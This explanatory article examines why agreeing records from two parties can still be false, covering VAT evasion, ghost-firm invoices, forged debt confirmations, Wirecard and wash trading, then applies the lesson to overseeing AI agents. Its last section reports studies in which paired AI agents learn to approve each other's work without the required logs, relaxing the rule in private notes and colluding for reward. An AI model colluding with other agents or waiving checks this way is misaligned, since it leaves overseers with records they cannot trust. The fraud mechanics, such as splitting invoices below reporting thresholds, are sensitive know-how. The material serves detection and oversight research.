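# False records that agree: detecting collusion between AI agents or their operators

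## What matching two parties' records can and cannot show

Most transactions leave at least two records, because each side keeps its own. Auditors, tax inspectors and exchanges check one party's record against the other's, a practice known as counterparty matching. It is cheap, requires no visit to a warehouse, and catches a lot of false bookkeeping. It fails when the two parties have agreed on what to write, or when one person writes both records. Tax offices and securities markets have long faced this problem. It now also affects the oversight of AI agents, programs that place orders, call tools and deal with other agents on someone's behalf, because overseers often know what an agent did only from logs.

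In a constructed example, a timber merchant delivers 40 pallets of boards to a builder for $10,000 on 3 March. The merchant records a sale and the builder records a purchase. An auditor who doubts the merchant asks for the builder's book and compares date, quantity and price. If the merchant invented a sale to impress a bank, the builder's book should contain no matching purchase. If the merchant hid a sale to save tax, the auditor has to start with the builder's purchases and look for each one among the merchant's sales. Auditing standards call the first a test of occurrence (did the recorded events happen?) and the second a test of completeness (was every event recorded?). *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies both terms to agents. Neither test can detect a sale that both parties left out of their books.

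A retailer's agent pays a data firm's agent $200 to clean a customer list. The retailer is its agent's operator, meaning the person or organisation that runs the agent and answers for it, and it holds the agent's activity log. That log is weak evidence by itself. Figuera (2026) points out in *Notarized Agents* that the code that may have misbehaved also writes the log, and that the operator can rewrite the log before anyone else reads it. So the overseer turns to the data firm's log. Under *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across organisations, the receiving organisation logs every request it allows, with the requesting agent's identifier, the time, the tool and a hash of the request's contents (a fingerprint that changes if the contents do). The two logs should then show the same request with the same fingerprint.

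Under that design, signatures stop an agent from later denying a logged action, unless someone has stolen its organisation's signing key. But they do not show whether anyone cleaned the customer list. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) states that a participant's signature on its own agents' records commits the participant to the records' accuracy but does not prove that the action happened. Two parties can therefore sign matching logs that are both false.

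### Where the check gets its force

A match is evidence that the records are accurate because a false entry by one party would normally conflict with an honest entry by the other. This holds only if the two parties are under separate control, have opposed interests in what the record contains, and have not coordinated their entries.

Separate control is the easiest of these to assume and to get wrong. If one operator directs both sides, matching compares that operator's account with itself, even when the two sides have different names, bank accounts and signing keys. Zhao gives a teaching example in which a firm's agent emails a document to an outside recipient. The agent's log refers to a permission, the firm's authorization server has a record of a user approving it for that recipient and that file, and the mail gateway recorded the delivery four seconds later with a matching hash. Zhao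 bases the finding on these three separately written records, which are strong evidence if the concern is that the agent misreports its own actions. But all three systems belong to the firm, so if the concern is that the firm lies, they are closer to one record than to three. Zhao's worksheet recommends that another party hold a checkpoint of the agent's log.

When the parties are agents, it can be hard even to identify them, because an agent is not a legal entity. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes identity binding, which authenticates a legal identity and links it to an agent or its actions. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged that it was too early to tell whether identity and logging schemes of this kind will work at scale. Even a working scheme would give the overseer only a name for each party, and the same owner can control both.

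When two parties have opposed interests, each has a reason to check the other's records. The builder does not want to owe $12,000 for a $10,000 delivery, and the retailer does not want to pay for a list nobody cleaned. But their interests are opposed only on particular entries. A buyer and seller want different prices, but both may be indifferent to the date, so a matching date is weaker evidence than a matching price. And if two agent operators both gain from looking busy, for example because a marketplace ranks them by completed jobs, their interests are no longer opposed, and neither has a reason to dispute a job that never took place.

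Even separate parties with opposed interests can coordinate to defeat the check, because the one who gains from a false entry can pay the one who loses. Collusion here means coordination between parties to a record that defeats the check each was meant to provide on the other. Cryptography does not rule it out. Figuera proposes that every service an agent calls should sign its own receipt of the call, so that the agent's owner need not trust the agent or its operator. The scheme assumes that at least one of those services is honest, and Figuera states that it cannot detect records that an operator and all the services fabricate together. Adding more services helps only to the extent that they are independent, because an operator who sets up ten services can have all ten sign matching receipts.

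### Value added tax as the model case

The best evidence that matching works comes from value added tax (VAT), which gives buyers and sellers opposing interests in whether a sale is recorded. A firm owes tax on its sales and deducts the tax on its purchases. At Chile's rate of 19%, the timber merchant owes $1,900 on the $10,000 sale and the builder deducts $1,900. The merchant would rather leave the sale unrecorded, but the builder wants a receipt to support the deduction, and that receipt puts the merchant's sale in the builder's records.

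*No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz, 2015) distinguishes two ways of cheating on a sale. Let s be the sale's true value, ŝ the value the seller reports and ĉ the value the buyer reports. In unilateral evasion, one side misreports and the books disagree, with ŝ < ĉ. In collusive evasion, the books agree on a false amount or both omit the sale, so ŝ = ĉ but neither equals s. Matching tests only whether ŝ equals ĉ, so it misses collusive evasion, where neither book records s.

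Two firms in the middle of a supply chain gain nothing jointly by colluding, and this protects the tax. If merchant and builder both omit the sale, the merchant saves $1,900 and the builder loses a $1,900 deduction. They do gain if the builder can also hide its own sales. Suppose the builder sells the boards on to households for $14,000 in cash. Households cannot deduct anything and do not need a receipt, so the builder can omit that sale without anyone's help. If both sales are hidden, the builder saves $2,660 in tax on the $14,000 but loses the $1,900 deduction, so it gains $760 on top of the merchant's $1,900. Pomeranz's general condition is that a firm joins a colluding chain only if it hides at least as much in sales as in purchases, and that such chains start with a firm that can evade alone and extend up to its suppliers. Inventing a purchase requires a different method, because somebody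 owes the tax on the matching sale. Ghost firms make this possible by issuing invoices and never paying the tax.

Pomeranz tested the mechanism with the Chilean tax authority. In one experiment, the authority sent letters hinting at a possible audit to about 102,000 randomly chosen firms and compared them with some 306,600 firms that got no letter. Median declared VAT among the recipients rose by about 12% at first, and the effect faded over about fifteen months. Among firms that sold both to consumers and to other firms, the letter raised the share reporting higher consumer sales than in the same month a year earlier by 1.33 percentage points. The share reporting higher sales to other firms changed by 0.12 points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

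An audit is more dangerous to a firm where the buyer holds a copy of the receipt, but Pomeranz thinks firms had already been reporting those sales more honestly because of the copy, and so had less to correct. The evidence is indirect, because consumer sales and business sales differ in other ways. Firms might also have read the letter as a warning about retail in particular, although there was no sign of that in interviews before the mailing.

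A second experiment looked at the mechanism more directly. The authority picked 5,600 very small, mostly rural firms that it suspected of evasion and warned a random half of them of a coming audit. Because of administrative delays and an earthquake, only about 27% went through the audit, but the authority identified 2,829 trading partners from their books. Suppliers of the warned firms became 4.28 percentage points more likely to declare more VAT than a year before, while clients showed no significant change. The theory predicts the increase among suppliers, because a warned firm's purchase records would expose their sales. It makes no clear prediction for clients, because a warning should raise their tax if the warned firm had been cheating alone and lower it if the firm and its clients had been colluding.

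These firms had cheated even though they had been under the VAT system all along. They probably assumed, correctly, that nobody would compare their records with their trading partners'. Pomeranz therefore calls the popular term "self-enforcement" misleading, since matching deters only people who expect someone to do it. Chile also didn't rely on matching to guard against forged receipts. The tax authority had to approve and stamp every receipt in advance, and it numbered them so that a firm had to account for gaps in the sequence.

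### When firms correct only the line under comparison

In 2011 and 2012, Ecuador's tax authority compared firms' declared revenue with what customers, card companies, banks and customs had reported about them, and sent almost 8,000 notices to firms that had declared less. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) reports that between 10% and 20% of these firms filed an amended return and most of the rest did nothing, though some notices never arrived.

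When the notice gave the authority's own figure, firms that did raise their reported revenue added 93 cents for each dollar of discrepancy. But amending firms also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every dollar of added revenue, so their reported profit hardly changed. They most often adjusted "Other Administrative Costs", which no customer or supplier could contradict. A match on revenue was therefore compatible with the same evasion as before, moved to a line that nobody was matching. The notices brought in roughly $2 million of tax, compared with the roughly $23 million they would have raised if the amending firms had corrected revenue alone.

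In the two rounds of notices that disclosed the authority's figure, 39% and 35% of amending firms reported exactly that figure, compared with 6% in the round that did not disclose it. The figure was in most cases a lower bound, since it left out things like cash sales to consumers, so an honest recount would often have produced a higher number. Many firms evidently copied the figure instead. If an overseer reveals one party's entry before asking for the other's, the second party can simply match it, and their agreement is then very weak evidence that the records are accurate.

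### Wash trades and fictitious invoices

Two kinds of false transaction recur wherever people rely on matched records. A fictitious invoice bills for goods or services that nobody supplied. A wash trade looks like market activity but leaves ownership and risk with the same party. The *Futures Glossary* of the CFTC, the US futures regulator, defines wash trading as giving the appearance of purchases and sales "without incurring market risk or changing the trader's market position".

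Two parties' records can match falsely because the parties are under common control or because an outsider cooperates, and exchange guidance on wash trades covers both cases. ICE's *Wash Sale FAQ* defines a wash trade by who owns the accounts. It includes trades between a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiaries, and also covers accounts whose common ownership is only partial. CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions (“FAQ”) Related to Rule 534 (“Wash Trades Prohibited”)* (2020) also covers anyone who accommodates a trade while knowing, or having reason to know, that it will have a wash result, which includes outsiders who cooperate.

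An investigator should look for different things in the two cases. A fictitious invoice records a delivery of boards that never reached the yard, so the investigator needs to check whether the goods arrived. A wash trade may really have gone through the exchange, and both accounts may have recorded it accurately, but it gives the false impression that two independent parties agreed on a price. There the investigator needs to check whether anything passed between different owners. Matching the two parties' records can't settle either question, even if they agree perfectly.

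### How far a match should lower suspicion

A constructed calculation gives the sizes involved. Suppose an overseer holds 10,000 records, of which 5% are false, and genuine records match the other party's 95% of the time (clerks make mistakes and systems drop entries). Let q be the share of false records that match. The chance that a matching record is false is then

0.05q / (0.05q + 0.95 × 0.95).

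Of the 9,500 genuine records, 9,025 match. If the 500 false records were all written by people acting alone, and 2% of them (10) match, a matching record has about a 0.1% chance of being false, compared with 5% for all records. If colluders wrote all the false records, and 99% of them (495) match, a matching record still has about a 5% chance of being false.

| Who wrote the 500 false records | False records that match | Chance that a matching record is false | Chance that a non-matching record is false |
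|---|---|---|---|
| People acting alone (q = 2%) | 10 | 0.1% | 51% |
| Colluders wrote one in ten | about 59 | 0.6% | 48% |
| Colluders wrote them all (q = 99%) | 495 | 5.2% | 1% |

In the bottom row, colluders match more reliably than honest people do, so a match very slightly raises suspicion (from 5% to 5.2%) and a mismatch lowers it. The middle row is probably closer to ordinary life. Matching is still useful overall in that case, but colluders wrote about five in six of the false records that pass the check, although they wrote only a tenth of all false records.

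All of these inputs are invented, and in practice q is the hardest to estimate. Past cases caught by matching are a poor guide, because matching catches only falsifiers whose records don't match. An overseer who estimates q from those cases will put it too low and trust matches too much.

### Honest agreement, shared error and collusion

Parties who talk to each other before closing their books are not necessarily colluding. Suppose a builder counts 38 pallets and the merchant's invoice lists 40. One telephones the other, they recount, and both books end up right. This coordination makes the records more accurate, but it also makes the match less informative, because both entries now rest on the same count instead of two separate ones. An overseer who can get the parties' original entries should prefer those.

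Two records can also agree on something false because of a shared error. Suppose the builder's software imports the merchant's invoice automatically. If the invoice lists 40 pallets but only 38 arrived, both books show 40 even though nobody lied. Two agents built on the same model could also misread the same delivery note in the same way, or one could accept the other's entry without checking it. Experiments on agents that check each other examine this last failure. Shared error, like collusion, puts q close to 1 in the calculation above, so the match carries almost no information.

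Telling the two apart therefore takes evidence about the pattern of the falsehoods. In Ecuador, Carrillo and colleagues had to consider whether the firms might simply have been careless. They noted that 28% of the notified firms had originally declared no revenue at all, which is an unlikely oversight. If firms had overlooked some real part of their business, the profit rate on the newly declared part should have resembled the rate they had declared before, but the correlation between the two was −0.01. Carrillo and colleagues concede that they cannot fully exclude other explanations, but carelessness would not explain why the added costs went disproportionately to lines that are difficult to verify.

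## How operators make both sides of a false transaction agree

An operator who books a false transaction needs a second record that agrees with it. A firm that wants to cut its tax bill can buy a matching invoice from a company that exists only to issue them. A borrower can pose as its own customers when a lender writes to them, and a trader can open the account on the other side of the trade. These schemes have to pass different checks, and some cost far more than others to maintain.

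### Buying an invoice from a ghost firm

Suppose the builder from the earlier example has had a profitable year. It buys an invoice for $10,000 of boards from a ghost firm, also called an invoice mill, which has no boards, yard or staff. At 19% VAT and, say, a 25% tax on profits, the invoice saves the builder $1,900 in VAT and $2,500 in profit tax, so it is worth buying at any price below $4,400.

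Someone has to register the ghost firm before its invoices can be used. A registry that checks only paperwork will accept the firm if the paperwork is in order. *Ghosting the Tax Authority* (Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues, 2023) reports that the owner on file may be a shell company, a dead person or a victim of identity theft.

The builder then enters the purchase in its tax filings. In Ecuador, the country studied, firms that deduct costs must file a list of their purchases with valid invoice numbers. A ghost firm's invoice passes this check because the firm is registered and the number is valid.

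Ecuador requires firms to make any payment above $5,000, VAT included, by bank transfer, cheque or card. The builder can avoid this by splitting its $11,900 bill into three invoices of just under $4,000 and claiming to have paid in cash. No money has to move except the ghost firm's fee. With a single invoice, the builder would have to make a real payment into a traceable bank account and trust the ghost firm to return the money.

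The state loses money because the ghost firm owes $1,900 of VAT and profit tax on the invoiced sale and pays neither. The two firms' records match if the ghost firm declares the sale but doesn't pay the tax. If it files nothing, they don't match, and the builder's deduction survives only because nobody compares the records in time. Carrillo and colleagues note that even countries with highly developed tax administrations do not manage to check in real time that one firm's deduction appears as another's income.

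### Who bought the invoices in Ecuador

The study starts from a list that Ecuador's tax authority drew up in 2016. The authority used audits, whistle-blowers and tax records to identify candidates, looking in particular for firms that declared little or no income although other firms listed them as large suppliers. It tried to reach the candidates at their registered addresses and by email, published the names of those it could not find, and let them prove that they existed. This process eliminated about 7% of the candidates and left 811 ghost firms. Carrillo and colleagues then searched other firms' filings for 2010 to 2015 for purchases from these ghost firms.

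About one firm in ten deducted at least one ghost invoice over the six years, and these invoices totaled $2.1 billion. In 2015, more than 7,000 firms, roughly 5% of those in the data, deducted ghost invoices, which made up on average 14% of the value of their purchase deductions. These figures are a lower bound, because the authority will have missed some ghost firms.

The buyers tended to be larger than other firms, with a median revenue in 2015 of $568,000 compared with $111,000. When the researchers assigned each firm's ghost purchases to its owners, the ratio of those purchases to personal income was almost 36 times higher for the top 1% of earners than for the bottom 80%. The data leave out the smallest sole traders, who could deduct costs without itemised receipts and so had little reason to buy false ones.

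Some buyers might have been innocent. A builder, for example, could have bought real boards from an unregistered merchant who supplied a ghost firm's invoice with them. To test this, Carrillo and colleagues compared the same buyers' purchases from ghost firms and from ordinary suppliers. Ghost purchases in December were more than twice the monthly average for January to June, while ordinary purchases were only about 6% higher. Of the ghost purchases, 6.5% were exact multiples of $500, compared with 0.7% of the ordinary ones. Part of that gap comes from small purchases, and excluding those below $400, the figures are 8.1% and 2.9%. Ghost invoices also clustered just below the $5,000 threshold, while ordinary invoices did not.

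The researchers conclude that many buyers knew what they were doing. The bump below the threshold is weaker evidence of this, since an unregistered merchant who borrows a ghost firm's invoice also wants to keep the payment out of a bank. The rise in December is harder to explain if the buyers were innocent, because by then a firm can see how much profit it has made and how large a false cost it needs.

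### What happened when the authority wrote to the buyers

Ghost firms vanish and reappear under new names, so in July 2016 the authority began to pursue their clients, which had real businesses to lose. It sent 2,382 notices to 1,589 companies about their corporate income tax. Each notice listed the costs the authority rejected and gave the company ten working days to file a corrected return.

Only about a quarter of the notices produced an amended return with lower costs within 90 days. Those amendments added $20.6 million to the companies' declared tax, an increase of 81% and more than $44,000 per company. Carrillo and colleagues had no randomly chosen control group and compared each company's return before and after its notice. This comparison is probably good enough, because companies rarely withdrew old deductions without a notice and amendments jumped after each large batch of notices.

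The companies that amended removed 98 cents of cost for every dollar in the notice. As with the revenue notices of 2011 and 2012, the authority had supplied the figure, so the close match is not evidence that the authority had found all their false purchases. Some companies also raised their claims for labour, inventory or finance, so total costs fell by only 72 cents on the dollar. This offset was much smaller than the one after the revenue notices.

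Pakistan gives some idea of how much revenue invoice mills can drain from a tax that pays refunds. An exporter typically charges no VAT on its foreign sales but reclaims the VAT on its purchases, so a false invoice can get it a cash refund, not just a lower tax bill. Waseem (2023), in *Overclaimed refunds, undeclared sales, and invoice mills*, used a large VAT cut in five major Pakistani industries to estimate that evasion there was 31% to 46% of potential revenue. That range includes sales that firms simply hid, so it overstates the loss from invoice mills alone. The estimate has also changed a lot since an earlier draft, Waseem (2019), which put the loss at 77% of the statutory rate.

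Raza reports in *Audits unmask PKR 123.59 billion sales tax fraud in 19 field offices* that government auditors in Pakistan traced the fraud to fake invoices from suspended and blacklisted taxpayers. If the suspensions came before the invoices, the tax authority could have stopped them by checking its own blacklist. Shah, an economist at Oxford and Pakistan's revenue board, finds that cross-matching, audit and recovery fail to deter VAT evasion in developing countries, but that a real-time, risk-based system succeeds. That makes sense if a ghost firm only needs to survive until its clients have filed their returns.

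### Answering the lender's question yourself

A lender usually can't inspect the books of a borrower's customers, but it can write to a customer and ask whether the debt exists, which auditors call a confirmation. The reply stands in for the second record. If the borrower can arrange to answer the letter itself, the reply will always agree with the invoice.

Lenders including HPS Investment Partners, the private-credit arm of BlackRock, say this happened to them. *BlackRock Ensnared by Loans Tied to Firms Accused of Fraud* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that they accuse two telecom companies, Broadband Telecom and Bridgevoice, of inventing the customer debts that secured their loans. The companies' owner, Bankim Brahmbhatt, disputes the fraud allegations through his lawyer, according to The American Bazaar. The account below is the lenders' version.

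HPS reportedly began lending to a company under Brahmbhatt's control in 2020 (Nicholson, *BlackRock’s HPS Among Lenders Suing Telecom Exec for Alleged $500M Fraud*). The borrowers submitted lists of unpaid invoices to large carriers such as T-Mobile and Telstra, and borrowed against them. Eden describes the checks in *The $430 Million Email*. Alter Domus, which administered the collateral, tested whether the lists added up and stayed within agreed limits, and an invented list can do both. Two accounting firms, Deloitte and CBIZ, compared invoices, contracts and emails with each other, and these agreed because the borrowers had supplied all of them.

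The lenders also had email confirmations from the customers, which should have been the strongest check, but the borrower had supplied the customers' addresses too. Bar & Bench's *Gujarat High Court freezes Bankai Group CEO's assets* describes emails, supposedly from the Belgian carrier BICS, that came from belgacomics.com instead of the company's real domain, bics.com. The plaintiffs say that investigators found 26 fabricated confirmations in the names of 18 telecom companies, covering about $158 million of receivables (money that customers owe).

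According to Eden, the borrower sent money from new loans through its collection accounts, so payments on the invented invoices arrived on schedule, though not from the carriers. Without those payments, the lender might have noticed that nobody was paying the invoices. Checking only whether cash had come in would not have exposed them.

Eden runs a company that sells software to factoring firms, which buy invoices and collect on them directly. He also treats the allegations as proven, so his claim that a factoring clerk would have caught the fraud in an afternoon deserves some suspicion. He concedes that only about 20% of factoring firms verify invoices on an ongoing basis. His more useful point is that the lenders' several checks all relied on one source. If the allegations are true, the invoice, the contract and the customer's reply all came from the borrower.

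### Where the HPS case stands

The lenders noticed the false domains in July 2025 and sued in New York the next month, and the companies went into bankruptcy. Wireless Estimator's *The great telecom invoice factoring illusion* reports that one affiliate, Carriox Capital, listed a secured debt to HPS of $552.7 million in its filings and valued the collateral at exactly the same amount. The lawsuit, however, alleges that many of the invoices behind that collateral were fictitious.

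Federal prosecutors in Brooklyn were looking into the companies by November 2025, according to a source in Bloomberg Law's *US Probes Telecom Companies That Borrowed From BlackRock’s HPS* (2025). The bankruptcy investigation has been slow, partly because an Indian vendor with links to Brahmbhatt keeps Broadband Telecom's emails and customer data under an outsourcing contract (Bloomberg Law, *Telco Company Accused of Fraud by HPS Seeks to Subpoena Vendor*, 2025).

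ElevenFlo, which follows bankruptcy cases, reported that by June 2026 the companies' restructuring officer was examining whether servers had been wiped, as well as purported write-offs of between $446 million and $641 million. The write-offs are dated 1 June 2025, about a month before the lenders noticed anything. Writing off a debt could clear an invented invoice from the books without any customer paying it, but the investigation was still open.

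On 2 November 2026 the Gujarat High Court in India froze assets of Brahmbhatt and his associates. Bar & Bench reports that the bankrupt companies asked for the order and want to recover about $243 million, and that a court-appointed officer had traced some $190 million to an affiliate in Mauritius. The judge found a prima facie case, which is not a finding of fraud but means that the claim is strong enough on its face to justify protecting the assets.

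GTR's *BroadRiver accuses UAE trader, brokers of receivables finance fraud* describes a lawsuit with similar allegations, in which an investor that bought receivables alleges that some of the emails documenting the sales did not come from the buyers' real domains. In a dispute over the metals trader Radiant World, real counterparties told at least five banks that some of the trader's invoices were not genuine, according to The Straits Times' *Jefferies fund wins Singapore asset freeze against Radiant World*. Radiant World denies wrongdoing. By contrast, the HPS lenders apparently did not hear from the real counterparties in their case until the summer of 2025.

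### Wirecard's missing balances

The German payments company Wirecard had a similar problem with bank balances. It reported large profits from partner firms in Asia and the Middle East that processed card payments on its behalf, and said the money sat in escrow accounts under a trustee. That claim explained why the profits never reached Wirecard's own bank accounts, where its auditor, EY, could have seen them arrive.

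EY needed evidence that the escrow balances existed. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that for several years EY had relied on documents from the trustee and from Wirecard itself, without asking the Singapore bank that supposedly held the money. Under auditing standards, auditors are supposed to keep control of confirmation requests to prevent this. Wirecard later claimed that the accounts were at two banks in the Philippines. Both banks said that Wirecard was not their client and that the documents in their names were false. On 22 June 2020 Wirecard announced that the missing €1.9 billion probably did not exist, and three days later it filed for insolvency.

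The banks in this case were real, and nobody had to imitate a customer's website for the earlier confirmations. The auditor accepted a trustee's word for what the bank held instead of relying on the bank itself. An overseer can make the same mistake with any intermediary chosen by the party under examination.

### Trading with yourself

A wash trade needs no forged documents. The operator only has to control both accounts.

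Opening both accounts is usually easy. An exchange that checks identities checks each customer separately, so if account A belongs to the operator's company and account B to a cousin, both pass. On a public blockchain, anyone can create as many addresses as they like, often with no identity check.

Suppose the operator holds 1,000 tokens in account A and a little over $10,000 in account B. It offers the tokens from A at $10 each, and a moment later bids $10 for the same quantity from B. Many exchanges block a trade if both orders carry the same customer identifier, but these orders carry different ones. A stranger could still buy the tokens first. The operator can make this less likely by choosing a market with few traders, or a price between the best bid and the best offer, where its two orders are first in line.

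The exchange settles the trade, and its records match those of both accounts. Account B then sells the tokens back to A, and the operator owns what it owned before, minus the fees. With a 0.1% fee on each side, every $10,000 trade costs $20, so $1 million of apparent trading costs $2,000.

An operator may accept that expense for several reasons. Many websites rank exchanges and tokens by volume, and $2,000 may be a cheap way to climb the list. The same trick works on a marketplace that ranks AI agents by completed jobs, where an operator whose agents hire each other loses only the commission. Some exchanges also pay traders for volume. If the reward were 0.3% of each trade's value, the same $1 million would earn $3,000, a profit of $1,000 after fees. The operator profits whenever the reward per dollar traded exceeds the combined fees on both sides.

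The third motive is to raise the price. If A and B trade the tokens back and forth at $10, $11 and $12, the price history shows a 20% rise that cost the operator almost nothing, because it was paying itself. To profit, the operator has to find an outsider who believes the price and buys at $12. An investigator who suspects this should therefore look for a real sale soon after the circular ones. If the motive was a reward, there may be no such sale, and the investigator should look for the exchange's payout instead.

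Software can also trade with itself without anyone planning it. In a 2021 settlement with the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, the CFTC found that the company had run two automated trading programs on its own market, and that their orders sometimes matched each other. It treated the resulting volume reports as reckless and misleading. It also found that a former employee had deliberately matched orders for six weeks in 2016 to make trading between litecoin and bitcoin look more active. In the trade records, a match between the two programs could look much like a deliberate wash trade.

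### What the schemes cost and what they leave behind

| Scheme | What the operator has to keep paying for | What an investigator can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost firm's invoice | The ghost firm's fee, and a new ghost firm when the authority finds the old one | A supplier with no premises or staff, unpaid tax, no delivery |
| False confirmation of a debt | Interest, and cash to imitate customers' payments | Replies from the wrong address, payments from the wrong account, a real customer who owes nothing |
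| Wash trade | Trading fees, and money tied up in the accounts | Accounts whose trades cancel out, and a common source for their funds |

Borrowing against invented invoices is the hardest to sustain because the debt grows. An operator that borrows $100 million at 10% a year, and pays the interest only by borrowing more, owes $161 million after five years. If the lender advances 80 cents per dollar of invoices, the operator needs $125 million of invented invoices at the start and $201 million by the end, even if it takes out nothing more for itself. Each new invoice may need another confirmation, and one slip in the replies, such as a domain that an analyst recognises, can expose the fraud. A false bank balance is easier to maintain because nobody has to appear to repay it, but it fails as soon as someone asks the bank directly or tries to spend the money.

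Ghost invoices don't build up a debt in this way, and one ghost firm can serve many clients, which saves money but concentrates the risk. In Ecuador, 10% of the ghost firms issued more than half of the ghost invoices that Carrillo and colleagues identified, and ten firms issued a quarter. Every client had listed its supplier's identifier in its own tax filings, so once the tax authority exposed a large ghost firm, it could look up all of that firm's customers.

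Wash trading costs the least per dollar of false activity, but the exchange or the blockchain records every trade. The operator can't delete those records, so it has to hide the link between its accounts, for example by funding them from different banks or adding more accounts to the circle. It could also bring in an outsider to take the other side of the trades. The accounts would then have different owners, but the outsider will want payment, might keep the tokens, and can tell an investigator about the arrangement.

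## How AI agents come to approve each other's unchecked records

The operators in these schemes knew their records were false and paid to make them agree, but AI agents can end up with matching records that nobody planned. When two agents check each other's work over many rounds, each may start to approve what the other submits without the evidence the rules require. This is called unverified acceptance. An overseer then has a record of the work and a matching record of its approval, even though the agent that approved the work never looked at it.

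### A rule that leaves only rejection

Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) built a game to study how AI agents come to approve each other's unchecked records in *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction*, and *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the game in detail. Two agents play ten episodes. In each episode, each agent gets its own task, such as testing code for bugs, extracting records or searching for data. It solves the task with software tools, saves an answer and retrieves a raw log of its tool calls. The agents then exchange messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work.

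An agent may accept only if it has received the other's complete raw log. But the agents get only five rounds of messages, with at most 200 characters in each, or about 1,000 characters in total. The logs typically run from 3,000 to 17,000 characters, so an agent that follows the rule never receives a complete log and has to reject every time.

The reward favours accepting. Both agents earn 10 points if a verdict matches whether the work was actually correct, even if the agent that gave it never saw the log. The instructions tell the agents to maximise their reward while complying with the rule. After each episode, they learn whether their verdicts were right, and each writes a private note on the result that stays in its memory.

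Agents reject each other's records at first, but in 93.6% of runs across ten models, both agents later accepted them without the log in at least one episode. The share of episodes in which this happened varied widely by model. On ten of the task sequences, Luo and colleagues found that it was 14% for Gemma 4 31B, 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and 82% for Claude Opus 4.6, which solved the most tasks.

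Shi, Zhang and Yang use the word "collusive" broadly, for all of these episodes. Some pairs agree in their messages to waive the rule. In others, one agent first relaxes it in private and the other does the same later. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, reran the game with three models and found that only 9 of 45 colluding pairs began with an explicit agreement. An overseer who searched the other 36 pairs' messages when the checking stopped would have found no deal.

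### Why accepting pays

Suppose the other agent's work is correct with probability p. An agent that hasn't seen the log can expect 10p points from accepting and 10(1 − p) from rejecting, so accepting scores higher on average whenever p is above one half. The model that Luo and colleagues studied most closely, Qwen3.6-27B, solves about 87% of its tasks. At that rate, accepting earns an average of 8.7 points and rejecting earns 1.3.

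The agents don't have to do this calculation, because the feedback leads them to the same result. An agent that follows the rule reads after most episodes that its verdict was wrong. By the fourth episode of one run, an agent had written in its notes, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and it accepted the record.

This pattern is common in the runs that Shi, Zhang and Yang published. Of 100 Qwen3.6 agents, 98 wrote a note that relaxed the rule before they first accepted without the log. Agents that were still rejecting switched to accepting in the next episode 63.8% of the time after such a note and 11.4% of the time after other notes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2% and 0%. The notes may partly reflect a change already under way, but they are a good warning sign for an overseer who can read them.

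An obvious remedy is to punish agents for approving bad work. Luo and colleagues calculate how large the penalty would have to be. They give +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, and subtract a further penalty λ when an agent accepts work that turns out to be wrong. On average, accepting then earns p − (1 − p)(1 + λ), and rejecting earns (1 − p) − p. Accepting still pays better as long as

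λ < (4p − 2) / (1 − p).

At p = 0.87, the penalty must exceed about 11 times the reward for a correct verdict. At p = 0.95 it must exceed 36 times the reward, and at p = 0.99 it must exceed 196 times. The better the agents are at their tasks, the less often a careless approver incurs the penalty, so it has to be larger to deter anyone. This is a reason to doubt that more capable agents will automatically be better checkers.

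But the formula does not predict which models collude. Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved similar shares of their tasks (86% and 83.5%) and so faced similar incentives, but their collusion rates were at opposite ends of the range, so something about the models themselves must also matter.

### What stops the habit once it has formed

Cahyono tested whether removing the reward would fix the problem, using GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on only the code tasks, with two rounds of messages. He let each pair play until both agents had accepted without the log in two episodes, then saved the pair's history. He resumed each history several times, changing one thing each time. The study has 15 histories per model and 1,325 runs in all.

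| Change after the habit had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Both agents' memory wiped, reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

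*Share of later episodes in which both agents accepted without the log, from Cahyono's results.*

Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude. So the agents needed the reward to start colluding, but most pairs continued without it. DeepSeek and Gemini agents hardly reacted even when told that rewards had ended.

Most pairs kept accepting work without the log even when Cahyono took 10 points from an agent each time it did so, whether or not the work was right. Under this penalty, accepting correct work earned nothing, the same as rejecting it, and accepting faulty work scored 20 points less than rejecting it, so an agent could never gain by accepting. One likely reason they continued is that most of the work was correct, so both choices usually earned the same score and the agents had little to learn from. An audit message that named the violation worked much better than the penalty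 on GPT-6-Luna, but had only a modest effect on DeepSeek and no clear effect on Gemini.

Replacing one of the two agents only partly fixed the problem. With the reward stopped, the newcomer never accepted a record without the log, but the agent that had kept its memory still did so in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. With the reward running, the newcomer often picked up the habit. Within five episodes, 13 of 15 Gemini pairs with one experienced colluder had accepted together without the log twice, compared with 4 of 15 pairs of fresh agents. For GPT-6-Luna, it was 15 of 30 compared with 2 of 15. All DeepSeek pairs did so, with or without an experienced colluder. The habit also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was built on a different model.

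Wiping both agents' memory ended collusion in every history, but wiping part of it usually did not. For each model, Cahyono removed only the past messages, only the private notes, or only the reasons given with each verdict. Collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations, all except GPT-6-Luna without its past messages.

Repairing the channel also worked immediately. Cahyono told the agents that complete logs could now be sent, and made one agent's work faulty in three episodes in a row. Agents that had been approving work without checking it now read the logs, and accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. An overseer should therefore check whether two agents that approve everything could have followed the rule before treating them as dishonest.

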